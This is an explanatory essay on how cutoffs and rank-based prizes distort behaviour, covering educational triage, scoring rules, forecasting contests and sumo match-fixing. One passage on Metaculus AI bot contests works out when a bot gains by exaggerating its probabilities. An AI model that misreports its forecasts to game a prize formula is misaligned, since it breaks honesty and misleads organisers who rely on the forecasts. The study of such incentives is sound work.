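Spending all six hours on the second pupil adds 0.45 to the expected number of passes. Giving each pupil two hours adds only 0.15, nearly all of it from the second pupil. The pupils gain six points in total either way, but a teacher who cares only about passes should spend no time on the first and third pupils.

The teacher also has a reason to help the strongest pupil less. Suppose the teacher also moves six hours of existing help from that pupil to the second pupil. The strongest pupil's expected score falls from 80 to 74, but their chance of passing falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The second pupil's chance rises from 72.6% to 96.4%.

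### Chicago before and after the law

Education researchers call this pattern educational triage. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked for it in Chicago's public schools, where the federal law took effect in 2002. Illinois had given the same test in 2001, when much less depended on the results. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth graders tested in 2002 with fifth graders tested in 2001 who had earned similar scores in third grade.

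Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed. This fits the example, in which the teacher gives the weakest pupil no extra hours but doesn't take any away.

In a comparison like this, some other change between 2001 and 2002 can look like an effect of the law. But Chicago had introduced similar reforms of its own in 1996, and Neal and Schanzenbach found the same pattern of gains after those. The proficiency standard also varied between grades and years, and their results suggest that teachers shifted attention towards pupils near the current standard. This is stronger evidence of triage than the gains in the middle alone, because a new textbook might suit average pupils best, but its benefits would not move with the standard.

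### Studies that found otherwise

Matthew Springer of Vanderbilt University found a different pattern in another state. He used autumn and spring maths scores for grades 3 to 8 from the first three years of the state's accountability programme. The tests covered more than 90% of the state's pupils. In Vanderbilt University's *Study finds schools don't target nearly proficient students* (2007), Springer explains that triage should produce the largest gains near the cutoff and poorer results for the weakest and strongest pupils. Instead, in schools that met their targets, the weakest pupils gained most, according to Education Week's *Study Finds No ‘Educational Triage’ Driven by NCLB* (2007). Pupils who were already proficient had small but statistically significant losses.

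*Status vs. Growth* reports similar results from ten years of data on pupils in North Carolina. It compares pressure on schools to raise the share of proficient pupils with pressure to raise pupils' growth from year to year. Pupils below the proficiency cutoff gained under both, more clearly in maths than in reading, and there was little or no sign that schools ignored those far below it. But only pressure to raise the share of proficient pupils lowered the reading scores of higher-achieving pupils.

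No Child Left Behind (NCLB) was introduced gradually, and states had some choice over which grades' scores counted first. Ballou and Springer (2017), in *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, used this to compare the same grade before and after its scores began to count. They generally found no evidence that pupils near the cutoff gained at the expense of much weaker ones, and inconsistent evidence of losses among the strongest pupils.

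Whether schools neglect their weakest pupils therefore seems to depend on local conditions. The example covers a single test, but a pupil far below the cutoff in third grade will take the test again in each of the next five years, so a school that plans ahead has a reason to help early. A low cutoff also puts more weak pupils within reach of passing. Neither repeated testing nor a low cutoff protects pupils well above the cutoff, and two of these three studies found losses among them.

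### Rewarding gains or ranks

The simplest alternative is to judge a school by its pupils' average gain. In the example, every hour then adds the same amount to the school's result, whichever pupil receives it. A policy brief from AEI, a Washington think tank, recommends focusing on gains instead of levels, and notes that many states had already started doing this. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, still requires states to report and use proficiency rates but also lets them count growth. A growth measure that counts only whether each pupil met a growth target has its own cutoff, so teachers would have a reason to focus on pupils close to meeting the target.

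Measuring average gains also requires a scale on which a point means the same thing every year. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, explain that test designers usually maintain this scale by repeating questions and formats, which makes the test easier to coach for. They cite reports that some Arizona teachers set maths story problems only in the format of one standard test, and that teachers in two other districts replaced writing assignments with practice at finding mistakes in prepared passages. States can also raise a proficiency rate without any change in teaching by making the test easier or lowering the cutoff.

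Their own scheme, pay for percentile, uses only ranks. The school authority compares each pupil with all the others who started the year at the same level in a similar class. At the end of the year, it works out the share of these peers whom the pupil matched or beat. It then adds up the shares for all of a teacher's pupils and pays the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total. Because the scheme never compares scores from different years, the authority can use a completely new test each time.

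Each comparison with a peer has a winner and a loser, so the scheme contains many cutoffs. Because every pupil is compared with peers of the same standard, these cutoffs don't cause triage. In Barlevy and Neal's basic model, a pupil's final achievement depends on their starting level, the teacher's effort, and luck, which varies equally for everyone. A little extra tutoring therefore raises a weak pupil's chance of beating a peer as much as a strong pupil's.

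With the numbers from the earlier example, each pupil starts with a 50% chance of beating any given peer, and the first hour of tutoring raises it by about 5.6 percentage points. If other teachers don't change their effort, six hours on one pupil raise that pupil's expected share of wins from 50% to 80%. Two hours on each of the three pupils raise each pupil's share from 50% to 61%. The second plan earns a slightly larger bonus, because extra hours help a pupil less once that pupil is likely to win.

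The authority can also set the bonus to match the value of what pupils learn. Suppose a point of achievement is worth $100 to society, and one more point raises a pupil's expected share of wins by 5.6 percentage points. A bonus of about $1,800 for beating every peer then makes the extra point worth about $100 to the teacher.

Ranks cannot show whether pupils as a whole are learning more, since one pupil can move up only if another moves down. Barlevy and Neal suggest tracking this with a separate test that has no consequences for teachers. They accept that their scheme does nothing to stop outright cheating or to reward qualities that tests don't measure, such as curiosity.

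*Pay by Design* describes a randomised trial of pay for percentile in 216 schools in western China. Pupils whose teachers were paid this way did better than those whose teachers earned bonuses for average scores or average gains, and the improvement extended across the class. The trial shows that pay for percentile can work well in practice, but it doesn't measure how much harm a proficiency cutoff does, because neither of the other two schemes had one.

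### Why a step can reward effort

A cutoff in the right place can also be the best way to reward effort. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) studies a forecaster who can choose whether to do research. The forecaster and the scorer start with the same prior, and research moves the forecaster's belief up or down from it. The scorer must use a proper score that pays between 0 and 1. The best score is the one under which research raises the forecaster's expected payment the most.

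For a single expected value, such as the probability of a yes/no event, the best score has one step, at the mean of the prior. If that mean is 0.5, this is the earlier rule that awards one point for putting more than half the probability on what happened. A forecaster with belief p can then expect a score equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5.

Suppose research is equally likely to move a forecaster's belief to 0.4 or to 0.6. Under the V-shaped score, the forecaster expects to score 0.5 without research and 0.6 with it, a gain of 0.1. Under 1 minus the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects to score 0.75 without research and 0.76 with it, a gain of 0.01. If the research is worth doing only for a gain of at least 0.05, only the V-shaped score makes it worthwhile.

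The limits on payment explain the difference. Research raises the expected payment only to the extent that the curve of expected payment against belief bends between the beliefs the research might lead to. Keeping payments between 0 and 1 limits the total change in the curve's slope to 2. The Brier score spreads this change evenly from 0 to 1, so only a fifth of it falls between 0.4 and 0.6, where a change in slope adds on average half as much to the reward for research as the same change at 0.5. The V-shaped score puts the whole change at 0.5, so its reward for research is ten times as large.

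The payments for the two reports are unequal when the prior is not 0.5. Suppose a student is reviewing a classmate's work, and the prior probability that an answer is correct is 0.8. Reporting above 0.8 should earn 0.25 if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. Reporting below 0.8 should earn 1 if the answer is wrong and nothing otherwise. A student who hasn't read the answer expects 0.2 from either report, so only reading it can raise the expected payment. This is a single-threshold test like those used for rain forecasts, with its threshold at the prior.

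Like other single-threshold tests, such a score is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper score fixes this with almost no loss. A score that is 99% V-shaped score and 1% Brier points is strictly proper, and in the earlier example it still rewards research with a gain of 0.0991.

Putting the step in the wrong place does more harm. If the scorer puts it at 0.7 and the research leads to a belief of 0.4 or 0.6, the forecaster reports below 0.7 in both cases and gains nothing. Under the Brier score, the forecaster would still gain 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that when the scorer doesn't know the prior, the Brier score's worst-case incentive is within a constant factor of the best that any score can guarantee.

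The best design also changes when the work covers several questions. Suppose a student reviews an essay on ten yes/no criteria, each with a prior of 0.5, and careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each one. If the score is the average of ten V-shaped scores, reading raises the student's expected score by 0.05. If the student instead chooses one criterion to be scored on, reading raises it by about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that reading settles at least one.

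A single proficiency cutoff at 60 gives the teacher a strong reason to help the pupil whose expected score is 57, and almost none to help the other two. If each pupil's cutoff were set at their own expected score, the first hour of tutoring would raise any pupil's chance of passing by about 8 percentage points. Pay for percentile has a similar effect, because each pupil's opponents are likely to score close to that pupil.

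### Rewarding precision

A V-shaped score encourages a forecaster to find out which side of the prior the truth is on, but gives little reason to learn more. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies an expert who forecasts a coin flip. The coin's probability p of landing heads is unknown, and every value of p is initially equally likely. Before forecasting, the expert can flip the coin as often as they like, but pays a cost c for each flip.

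Let R(p) be the expected score of an honest expert who believes p. After n flips, one more flip raises the expected score by about

p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2n²),

where R″(p) measures how sharply the curve bends at p. The expert stops when this falls below c, so the number of flips is about

√(p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2c)).

Neyman and colleagues compare scores by adjusting them so that an expert with no information expects 0 and one who knows p expects 1 on average. For the Brier score, R″ is then 24 for every p. If each flip costs 0.0001, the expert flips a fair coin about 173 times and a coin with p = 0.9 about 104 times.

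Where R is straight, R″ is zero and small improvements in the estimate do not raise the expected score. Under a V-shaped score, an expert who is nearly certain that p is above 0.5 therefore stops gathering information, without learning whether p is 0.7 or 0.9. The best score for precision must have an R that curves everywhere, which makes the score strictly proper.

Neyman and colleagues calculate an index for each score that is proportional to the expert's average error when flips are very cheap. The lowest possible index is 0.253. The log score has 0.260 and the Brier score 0.279, so their average errors are about 3% and 10% larger than the minimum. Simulations with more expensive flips gave similar results.

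The two studies reach different answers because they address different problems. Li and colleagues want to persuade someone to do a fixed piece of research rather than skip it, and they limit every payment. Neyman and colleagues want the forecaster to keep refining an estimate, and they limit only the average payment, which allows unbounded scores such as the log score. Li's problem is that of a teacher who wants students to read an essay before marking it, and Neyman's is that of a weather service that wants to know whether the chance of rain is 70% or 90%.

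### When the agent can add risk

Steps become much less useful when people can gamble with the result. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) models an employee who works, sees roughly what their output will be, and can then add risk to it without changing its average. A fund manager who is behind late in the year can do this by switching to riskier investments.

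Suppose output can't fall below 0, and an employee earns a $100 bonus for producing at least 10 units. If gambling were impossible, an employee certain to finish at 9 units would gain $100 by producing one more. But an employee heading for 9 can take a fair gamble that ends at 10 units with probability 90% and at 0 with probability 10%. The gamble is worth $90 on average, so producing the tenth unit without gambling adds only $10 to the expected bonus.

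An employee on track for 6 units can likewise gamble for a 60% chance of the bonus. Each unit up to the tenth is therefore worth $10, and further units are worth nothing. This is the gambler's problem at fair odds. The employer could get the same effort without the gambling by paying $10 per unit up to 10 units.

A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.5 may put it at 0.4 or 0.6 after doing research, but the average of those beliefs is still 0.5. A fair gamble similarly spreads an employee's output around an unchanged average. A payoff that bends upwards rewards both kinds of spread. The forecaster can spread their honest beliefs only by learning something, so a step in the payoff rewards useful work. But the employee can spread their output by gambling, without producing more on average.

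Barron and colleagues prove that an employer who doesn't like risk can do no better than to remove every upward bend from the employee's payoff. If the employee is indifferent to risk and can't be made to pay the employer more than some fixed amount, the best contract is a straight line, with the same pay for every extra unit of output. If the employee couldn't gamble, the employer would want to pay only for the highest outputs, because they are the strongest evidence of hard work. A straight line is as close to that as the employer can get without encouraging gambles. An employee who dislikes risk may need a contract that becomes flatter at high outputs.

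Deterring gambles can be expensive. Suppose an employer pays $5 for each unit above the worst possible output, so that pay never falls below zero. If the worst possible output is 0, an employee who produces 10 units earns $50. If a gamble could bring output down to −100, the same employee earns $550. As the possible losses grow, the employer is better off accepting less effort.

If gambling is costly for the employee, the best contract can bend upwards a little. In an example from Barron and colleagues, the cost rises with the variance of the gamble, and the best contract is a straight line plus a term that grows with the square of output. This is the most upward bend that still makes gambling unprofitable. A jump in pay still fails, because an employee just short of it needs only a small, low-cost gamble to have a very good chance of reaching it.

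Employees can exploit a step without taking risks if they control when their output counts. A salesperson who sells an average of 6 units a month and earns a bonus for selling 10 can record 10 units in three months out of five and none in the other two, earning the bonus 60% of the time, as in the gamble. Barron and colleagues show that the timing and gambling problems are mathematically the same, and cite studies in which salespeople moved sales between periods in this way. Paying only on the annual total would remove the incentive to move sales within the year, but many firms use the same monthly or quarterly targets throughout.

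## Forecasting contests that reward only the top few

In a contest with one prize, the score a forecaster needs depends on how well the others do. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two people forecast one event and the better Brier score wins. Suppose Ana believes the event has a probability of 0.8 and expects Ben to report 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she expects to win only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95, she expects to win if the event happens, which raises her chance to 80%. Because the prize depends only on ranking, she does better by reporting 0.95, even though it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825 (lower is better).

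Ben can overtake Ana in the same way by reporting 0.97, and neither has a reason to stop below 1. If both report 1, they tie, and the organiser learns only that both think the event is more likely than not.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. They analysed both the best response to an honest rival and the equilibrium in which the rival also wants to win. They also showed how a decision-maker can revise the probability of an event after hearing from competitive forecasters. This is impossible once everyone reports 1, because different beliefs then produce the same report.

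### Betting on basketball upsets

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest on the US college basketball tournament. Entrants submit a probability for every possible pairing before the games begin, and only the top few win money. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, did not submit his most accurate probabilities. In an interview quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he explains that he modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, simulated the contest 10,000 times, and looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five.

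Landgraf estimated that his honest probabilities had a 15% chance of finishing in the top five and that his optimised submission had a 25% chance. Part of that gain came from entering twice, which the rules allowed, so the comparison overstates the benefit of misreporting alone.

A simpler strategy is to bet on an upset. Michael Lopez and a colleague won the first contest, in 2014. In *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, Lopez estimates that giving a probability of 1 to a single first-round upset would have raised their chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. Under the contest's log score, a wrong claim of certainty ruins an entrant's score, but finishing last wins the same as finishing twentieth.

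One team that picked upsets finished third in 2016 and in the bottom 15 the next year. Arfa (2015), who finished 79th of 341 teams, advised future entrants to "gamble more" by adjusting a few games by hand, and thought most of the top and bottom teams had done this.

Lopez and his colleague refused to pick upsets but did exploit their second entry. They submitted the same probabilities twice, except that in the final one entry gave the team from the left half of the draw a 100% chance of winning and the other gave the team from the right half a 100% chance, so one of the two was bound to score perfectly on that game. Lopez estimated that this roughly doubled their chance of winning the contest. Another entrant in 2014 used several names to submit the same forecasts with a different upset in each, and ranked ahead of them until Kaggle disqualified him.

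These figures are the entrants' own estimates and depend on how well each entrant modelled the rest of the field. The incentive probably grows with the number of rivals, because winning then takes a more exceptional score. The 2026 contest had 3,485 entries (LaRock 2026, *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*).

Lopez proposes asking for the winning margin instead of a probability, since an upset is then a less obvious bet, but forecasters can still gain by misreporting. In another example from Witkowski and colleagues, three forecasters know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest forecast wins. If all three report the average, 0.5, each has a one-third chance of winning. If one reports 0.499 while the others stay at 0.5, that forecaster wins whenever the number is lower than 0.499, almost half the time. The best misreport is just beside the honest answer,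 and reporting 0 would win only a quarter of the time.

### Standings, titles and timing

When forecasters can see the standings, the best misreport depends on their position. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football forecasting contests in the mathematics department at York. Forecasters in second or third place with a few games left have a reason to submit forecasts bolder than their beliefs. MacKay was once leading at that stage and did the opposite, submitting cautious probabilities that turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been copying throughout. Two forecasters who submit the same probabilities get the same score, so the leader's margin can't shrink.

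MacKay concludes that everyone should submit all their forecasts in advance. That stops people from reacting to the standings, but Landgraf submitted in advance too and still had a reason to misreport.

Like a cash prize, a title reserved for the top few can lead forecasters to aim for a high rank rather than for accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, note that people could also earn the title on a public site, Good Judgment Open, by making more than 100 forecasts and finishing in the top 2%.

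Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numerical questions, 30 varied rivals and one forecaster who knew the exact distribution behind each answer. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. The best distortion of one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two forecasts raised it to 17.3%. Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many distortions, each tested with 5,000 simulated contests, so luck probably accounts for a little of the gain. With about ten questions or more, the incentive to distort any one forecast was much smaller.

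They also found a flaw that has nothing to do with ranking. Good Judgment Open and similar sites averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer "no". If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. The expected penalty from an initial report r is

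0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.74, although the forecaster believes 0.1. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a solution. Metaculus, another forecasting site, always averages over the full scheduled period, even if the question resolves early. The two weeks then have the same weight whatever happens, and the best report is 0.1.

### When the most accurate forecaster loses

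Even if everyone forecasts honestly, the most accurate contestant can lose. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 honest contestants and 100 yes/no questions, scored by squared error. The contestants' typical errors, measured against the true probabilities, were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

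This happened even though the more accurate of two forecasters usually beats the other. In the same model, a forecaster with no error beats one with a typical error of 0.1 in 87% of contests.

Aldous explains the result with 100 fair coin tosses. A perfect forecaster reports 0.5 every time and scores exactly 25, where lower is better. A less accurate forecaster reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random and expects to score 26, but has about a 14% chance of scoring below 25, which happens if at least 56 of the 100 reports lean towards the actual outcome. With 20 such rivals, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 95%. Adding a second perfect forecaster would not change this, because both would score 25.

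The effect is weaker when nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous raised the smallest typical error above zero, the chance of winning soon began to fall with rank, but winners were still spread widely across the field. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so as a group they submit fewer of the different combinations of forecasts that could win by luck.

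Evidence from the Good Judgment Project suggests that its cutoff selected for skill. Aldous quotes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions in later years instead of falling back towards the average. A skilled forecaster is also more likely to make a top-2% cutoff than to win a single prize, because making the cutoff doesn't require beating the luckiest rival.

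### Prizes for AI forecasters

Metaculus runs contests for AI systems that forecast without human help. Metaculus (2026) announced a summer contest with $50,000 in prizes and 300–500 questions, and a series of two-week contests, each with $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions. The rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) allow each user to enter only one bot for prizes, which rules out the paired entries that Lopez used.

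Metaculus divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each entrant's total peer score, so the prizes do not depend directly on rank. An entrant's peer score on each question is 100 times the difference between their log score and the average log score of the others, so higher is better. Entrants with negative totals get nothing. On one leaderboard, a bot with 4,020 points earned $9,658 and one with 2,737 points earned $4,477.

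In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that Metaculus chose in 2024 to award prizes in proportion to the square of a forecaster's total score because prizes in proportion to the total itself would have spread the money too thinly. Applied to past contests, the square gave an average of 21% of the pool to the best forecaster and 73% to the top ten, compared with 41% and 61% under the previous system. Sylvain's five criteria for the choice include simplicity and fairness to latecomers, but not honest reporting.

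Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for contests with enough independent questions. The total is proper, but squaring it makes each extra point worth more to an entrant who already has more points. Suppose a bot has one question left and believes the probability is 80%, while all its rivals report 70%, and its share of the pool is so small that its own score barely affects the sum of all the squares. An honest report earns about 13 points if the event happens and loses about 41 if it doesn't.

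If the bot starts with 1,000 points, an extra point is worth about 6% more if the event happens than if it doesn't. The best report is 81%, and it raises the expected prize by less than 0.01%. If the bot starts with 100 points, an extra point is worth almost twice as much if the event happens. The best report is then 99.9%, the highest Metaculus allows, and it raises the expected prize by 34%. If the event doesn't happen, the bot ends with a negative total, but that pays the same as zero.

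The incentive to misreport is negligible for bots with thousands of points. It is strong for bots near zero, but they have little prize money at stake. The incentive could matter more in contests with fewer questions, where totals are usually smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces such a contest, with about 35 questions and $10,000 in prizes, open to AI agents.

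To save on administration, Metaculus also pays no prize below $50 in contests ending after 1 June 2025. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an earlier example of a $1,000 pool in which totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 points earn $762, $190 and $48. Under the cutoff, the third forecaster would get nothing, and so would have a reason to gamble for a few more points.

Rank still matters to developers who want publicity. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest against human forecasters, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Bots could not win prize money there, so their reward was a high rank. Luck can decide such ranks. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that none of the top ten among the 173 entrants in the spring 2026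 bot contest clearly stood out from the others.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues call a contest strictly incentive compatible if the honest report always gives a forecaster a strictly better chance of winning than any other report. They prove that no contest can achieve this if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. This is because each forecaster then either wins or loses, and a payoff with finitely many values always leaves some reports tied.

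Drawing the winner at random avoids this limit, because a forecaster's chance of winning can take any value between 0 and 1. But everyone's chances must add up to 1. Making each forecaster's chance equal to their share of the total points ensures this but rewards misreporting. Suppose Ana believes an event has probability 0.5, Ben reports 1, and both earn 1 minus their Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, Ben has no points and Ana wins with any report below 1. Her report therefore affects her chance of winning only if the event happens, in which case a higher report earns her more points. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises her overall chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

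The solution is to subtract the rivals' points instead of dividing by them. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, had used this idea for cash payments. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), each of n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own points − average points of the others).

The points must come from a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. The chances add up to 1 because the differences cancel. Ana's report affects only her own points, and her chance of winning rises linearly with them, so the report with the best expected score also gives her the best chance of winning. This holds even if she thinks her rivals know more than she does.

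The table returns to the first example, in which Ana believes 0.8 and Ben reports 0.9.

| Ana's report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Chance by Ana's own belief | Chance if the better score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% | 80% |

Exaggerating now lowers Ana's chance, though only by about one percentage point.

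ELF makes honesty optimal but leaves most of the result to luck. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of forecasters, so in a contest with 100 forecasters even a perfect one wins at most 2% of the time. Adding questions doesn't raise this limit, because ELF averages each forecaster's chances over all the events. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, ELF picks the more accurate forecaster at least as often as any other strictly incentive-compatible contest that treats both alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favours the more accurate one.

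### One lottery for each event

The second method, I-ELF, holds a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. Reporting honestly is still the best strategy because it gives a forecaster the best chance of winning each lottery, and winning one more lottery can only help.

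This argument requires forecasters to believe that the events are independent, so that they can learn nothing about the other events from one event's outcome or from rivals' forecasts for it. Suppose that 20 questions all depend on the same election. A forecaster might expect to win most of the other lotteries easily if the government is re-elected, but to be level with a rival if it loses. The twentieth lottery then matters only if the government loses, so the forecaster does best to shift the forecast for that question towards what they would expect after a defeat. ELF, by contrast, works however the events are related.

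I-ELF also needs a very large number of questions to identify the better forecaster. In Aldous's model, a perfect forecaster facing a rival with a typical error of 0.1 wins an ordinary 100-question contest 87% of the time if both are honest. Under I-ELF, the perfect forecaster has about a 50.5% chance of winning each lottery, and so wins a 100-question contest only about 54% of the time. Reaching 87% would take roughly 15,000 questions.

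With 300 contestants and 100 questions, I-ELF would be close to a random draw, because a perfect forecaster's chance of winning each lottery would be only about 3% higher than the average of 1 in 300. But in Aldous's simulation, an ordinary contest did no better at finding the most accurate forecasters, who never won.

An organiser who cares more about getting good forecasts than about picking a deserving winner may not mind some exaggeration. According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and others showed in 2013 that a simple average of strategic forecasts can be more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Averages of honest forecasts are often not extreme enough, and exaggeration partly corrects this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts already include this correction and work best with honest reports. With these methods, organisers can decide how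 far to push the average towards 0 or 1, instead of depending on how much each contestant wants to win.

Even a contest that rewards honest forecasts discourages contestants from helping each other. Under ELF, Ana's chance of winning falls when Ben's score improves, so she has a reason to keep useful evidence to herself. Sempere and Lawsen found signs of this on Metaculus in 2021, when nine of its top ten forecasters left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said they had started commenting less, especially in contests with cash prizes, because they saw no benefit in sharing.

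### Paying individuals by lottery

Experimenters use a similar lottery to pay people who aren't competing. The experimenter draws a number at random between 0 and 1 and pays a fixed prize if the participant's Brier score is below it. The chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier score. The random number is a pass mark and there are only two payoffs, but honesty is strictly best because nobody knows the pass mark in advance. Attitudes to risk don't matter, since anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of getting it.

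Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui tested this method in the laboratory and reported in 2013 that it drew out more accurate beliefs than paying a Brier-based score in money. But in 2022, David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson found that participants misreported more often when the experimenters explained the method's incentives to them.

The weak penalty for small misreports may be part of the reason. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers a participant's chance of winning the prize by only one percentage point, and by half a point in a two-person ELF contest. Organisers who adopt such a lottery might therefore do better to tell contestants that honesty gives them the best chance, and give the formula only to those who ask.

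## Sumo tournaments and the eighth win

In a contest that rewards only the top few, each competitor gains when the others do badly. Judging everyone against a fixed cutoff removes that rivalry, but it can give one competitor a reason to lose to another on purpose. Professional sumo in Japan is a well-documented case.

Sumo's top two divisions have about 66 wrestlers, who each fight 15 bouts in each of six tournaments a year. A wrestler with eight or more wins in a tournament moves up the official ranking, and one with seven or fewer moves down. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) found that an extra win typically improves a wrestler's next rank by about three places, but the eighth win improves it by about 11.

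A sumo wrestler's rank determines his salary and privileges. Duggan and Levitt estimate that one place in the ranking is worth roughly $3,000 a year on average. The wrestler ranked 40th earned about $170,000 a year, while the one ranked 70th, just below the top two divisions, earned about $15,000.

### A bargain between two wrestlers

Suppose that on the last day a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses, and that each has an even chance in an honest bout. Winning instead of losing is worth 11 places in the rankings to the first wrestler and three to the second. If the second loses on purpose, the first gains 5.5 places on average and the second loses 1.5. If each place is worth $3,000, any payment between $4,500 and $16,500 from the first wrestler to the second leaves both better off.

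The first wrestler can also return the favour by losing the next time they meet. The table shows how many places each wrestler expects to gain from the two bouts, compared with losing both, assuming that a win in the second bout is worth three places to either of them.

| Arrangement | Wrestler on 7–7 | Wrestler on 8–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest bouts | 7 | 3 |
| The second wrestler gives way now, the first gives way next time | 11 | 3 |
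| The same, plus a payment worth one place | 10 | 4 |

The returned win only makes up for the second wrestler's earlier loss, so he also needs a small payment for both wrestlers to profit. The payment is unnecessary if he needs an eighth win when they next meet, because the returned win is then worth far more to him. The pair gain places at the expense of other wrestlers, since everyone shares one ranking list.

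More generally, let q be the first wrestler's chance of winning honestly, V the value of the win to the first wrestler and v its value to the second. A fixed bout gains the first wrestler (1 − q)V and costs the second (1 − q)v, so together they gain

(1 − q)(V − v).

This is positive only if the win is worth more to the wrestler who receives it. Two wrestlers on 7–7 have nothing to trade, because the eighth win is worth the same to both. Hori and Iwamoto's *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* (2013) extends a model of this kind to include the risk of injury in a real fight, the risk of punishment for fixing a bout, and the trouble wrestlers may have raising the money.

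### Eleven years of results

Duggan and Levitt examined almost every bout in the top two divisions from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts among 281 wrestlers. They found that 12.2% of wrestlers finished a tournament with seven wins and 26.0% with eight. If every bout were an even contest, both figures would be 19.6%.

On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win beat opponents who didn't about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, counting wrestlers who could still finish on either side of the cutoff. If fixing accounts for the whole excess on the last day, about half of those bouts were fixed, since fixing raises the chance of winning from about 50% to 100%. *Freakonomics*, Levitt's later book with Stephen Dubner, reports that wrestlers on 7–7 won about 80% of their bouts against wrestlers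 on 8–6, compared with an expected 48.7%.

When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had needed the win in the earlier bout won about 7 percentage points less often than expected. By the meeting after that, results had returned to normal.

The excess also disappeared in the May 1996, November 1999 and January 2000 tournaments, which took place amid press coverage of match-fixing allegations. Three tournaments are a small sample, and the difference from other tournaments was statistically significant in only two of Duggan and Levitt's three calculations.

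### Collusion or extra effort

A wrestler on 7–7 has more to gain and may try harder. The opponent may ease off, as a teacher may with pupils who are safely past a pass mark. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) notes that this kind of test gives evidence of collusion only if a wrestler's ability to win doesn't change when the eighth win is at stake. Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that differences in effort could not explain.

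The rematches are the paper's best evidence of an exchange. Wrestlers who had won when they needed the eighth win did about 10 percentage points worse in the next meeting with the same opponent than in the meetings before and after it. Those who had lost did not do worse in the next meeting, as expected if they had no favour to return.

Revenge probably doesn't explain why a beaten opponent does better in the rematch either. A revenge effect should follow other defeats too, but Duggan and Levitt found that a wrestler who had beaten an opponent was, if anything, slightly more likely to win again. The winner's chances in the rematch also didn't fall after bouts that both wrestlers had needed to win, although those defeats hurt the loser most.

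Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers returned about two thirds of the excess wins in the next meeting. Their table suggests about half, since the wrestlers' win rate was 15 percentage points above expectation in the first bout and 7 points below it in the next. By either estimate, some favours were not returned, so Duggan and Levitt suspect that wrestlers also paid cash, though the data contain no evidence of it.

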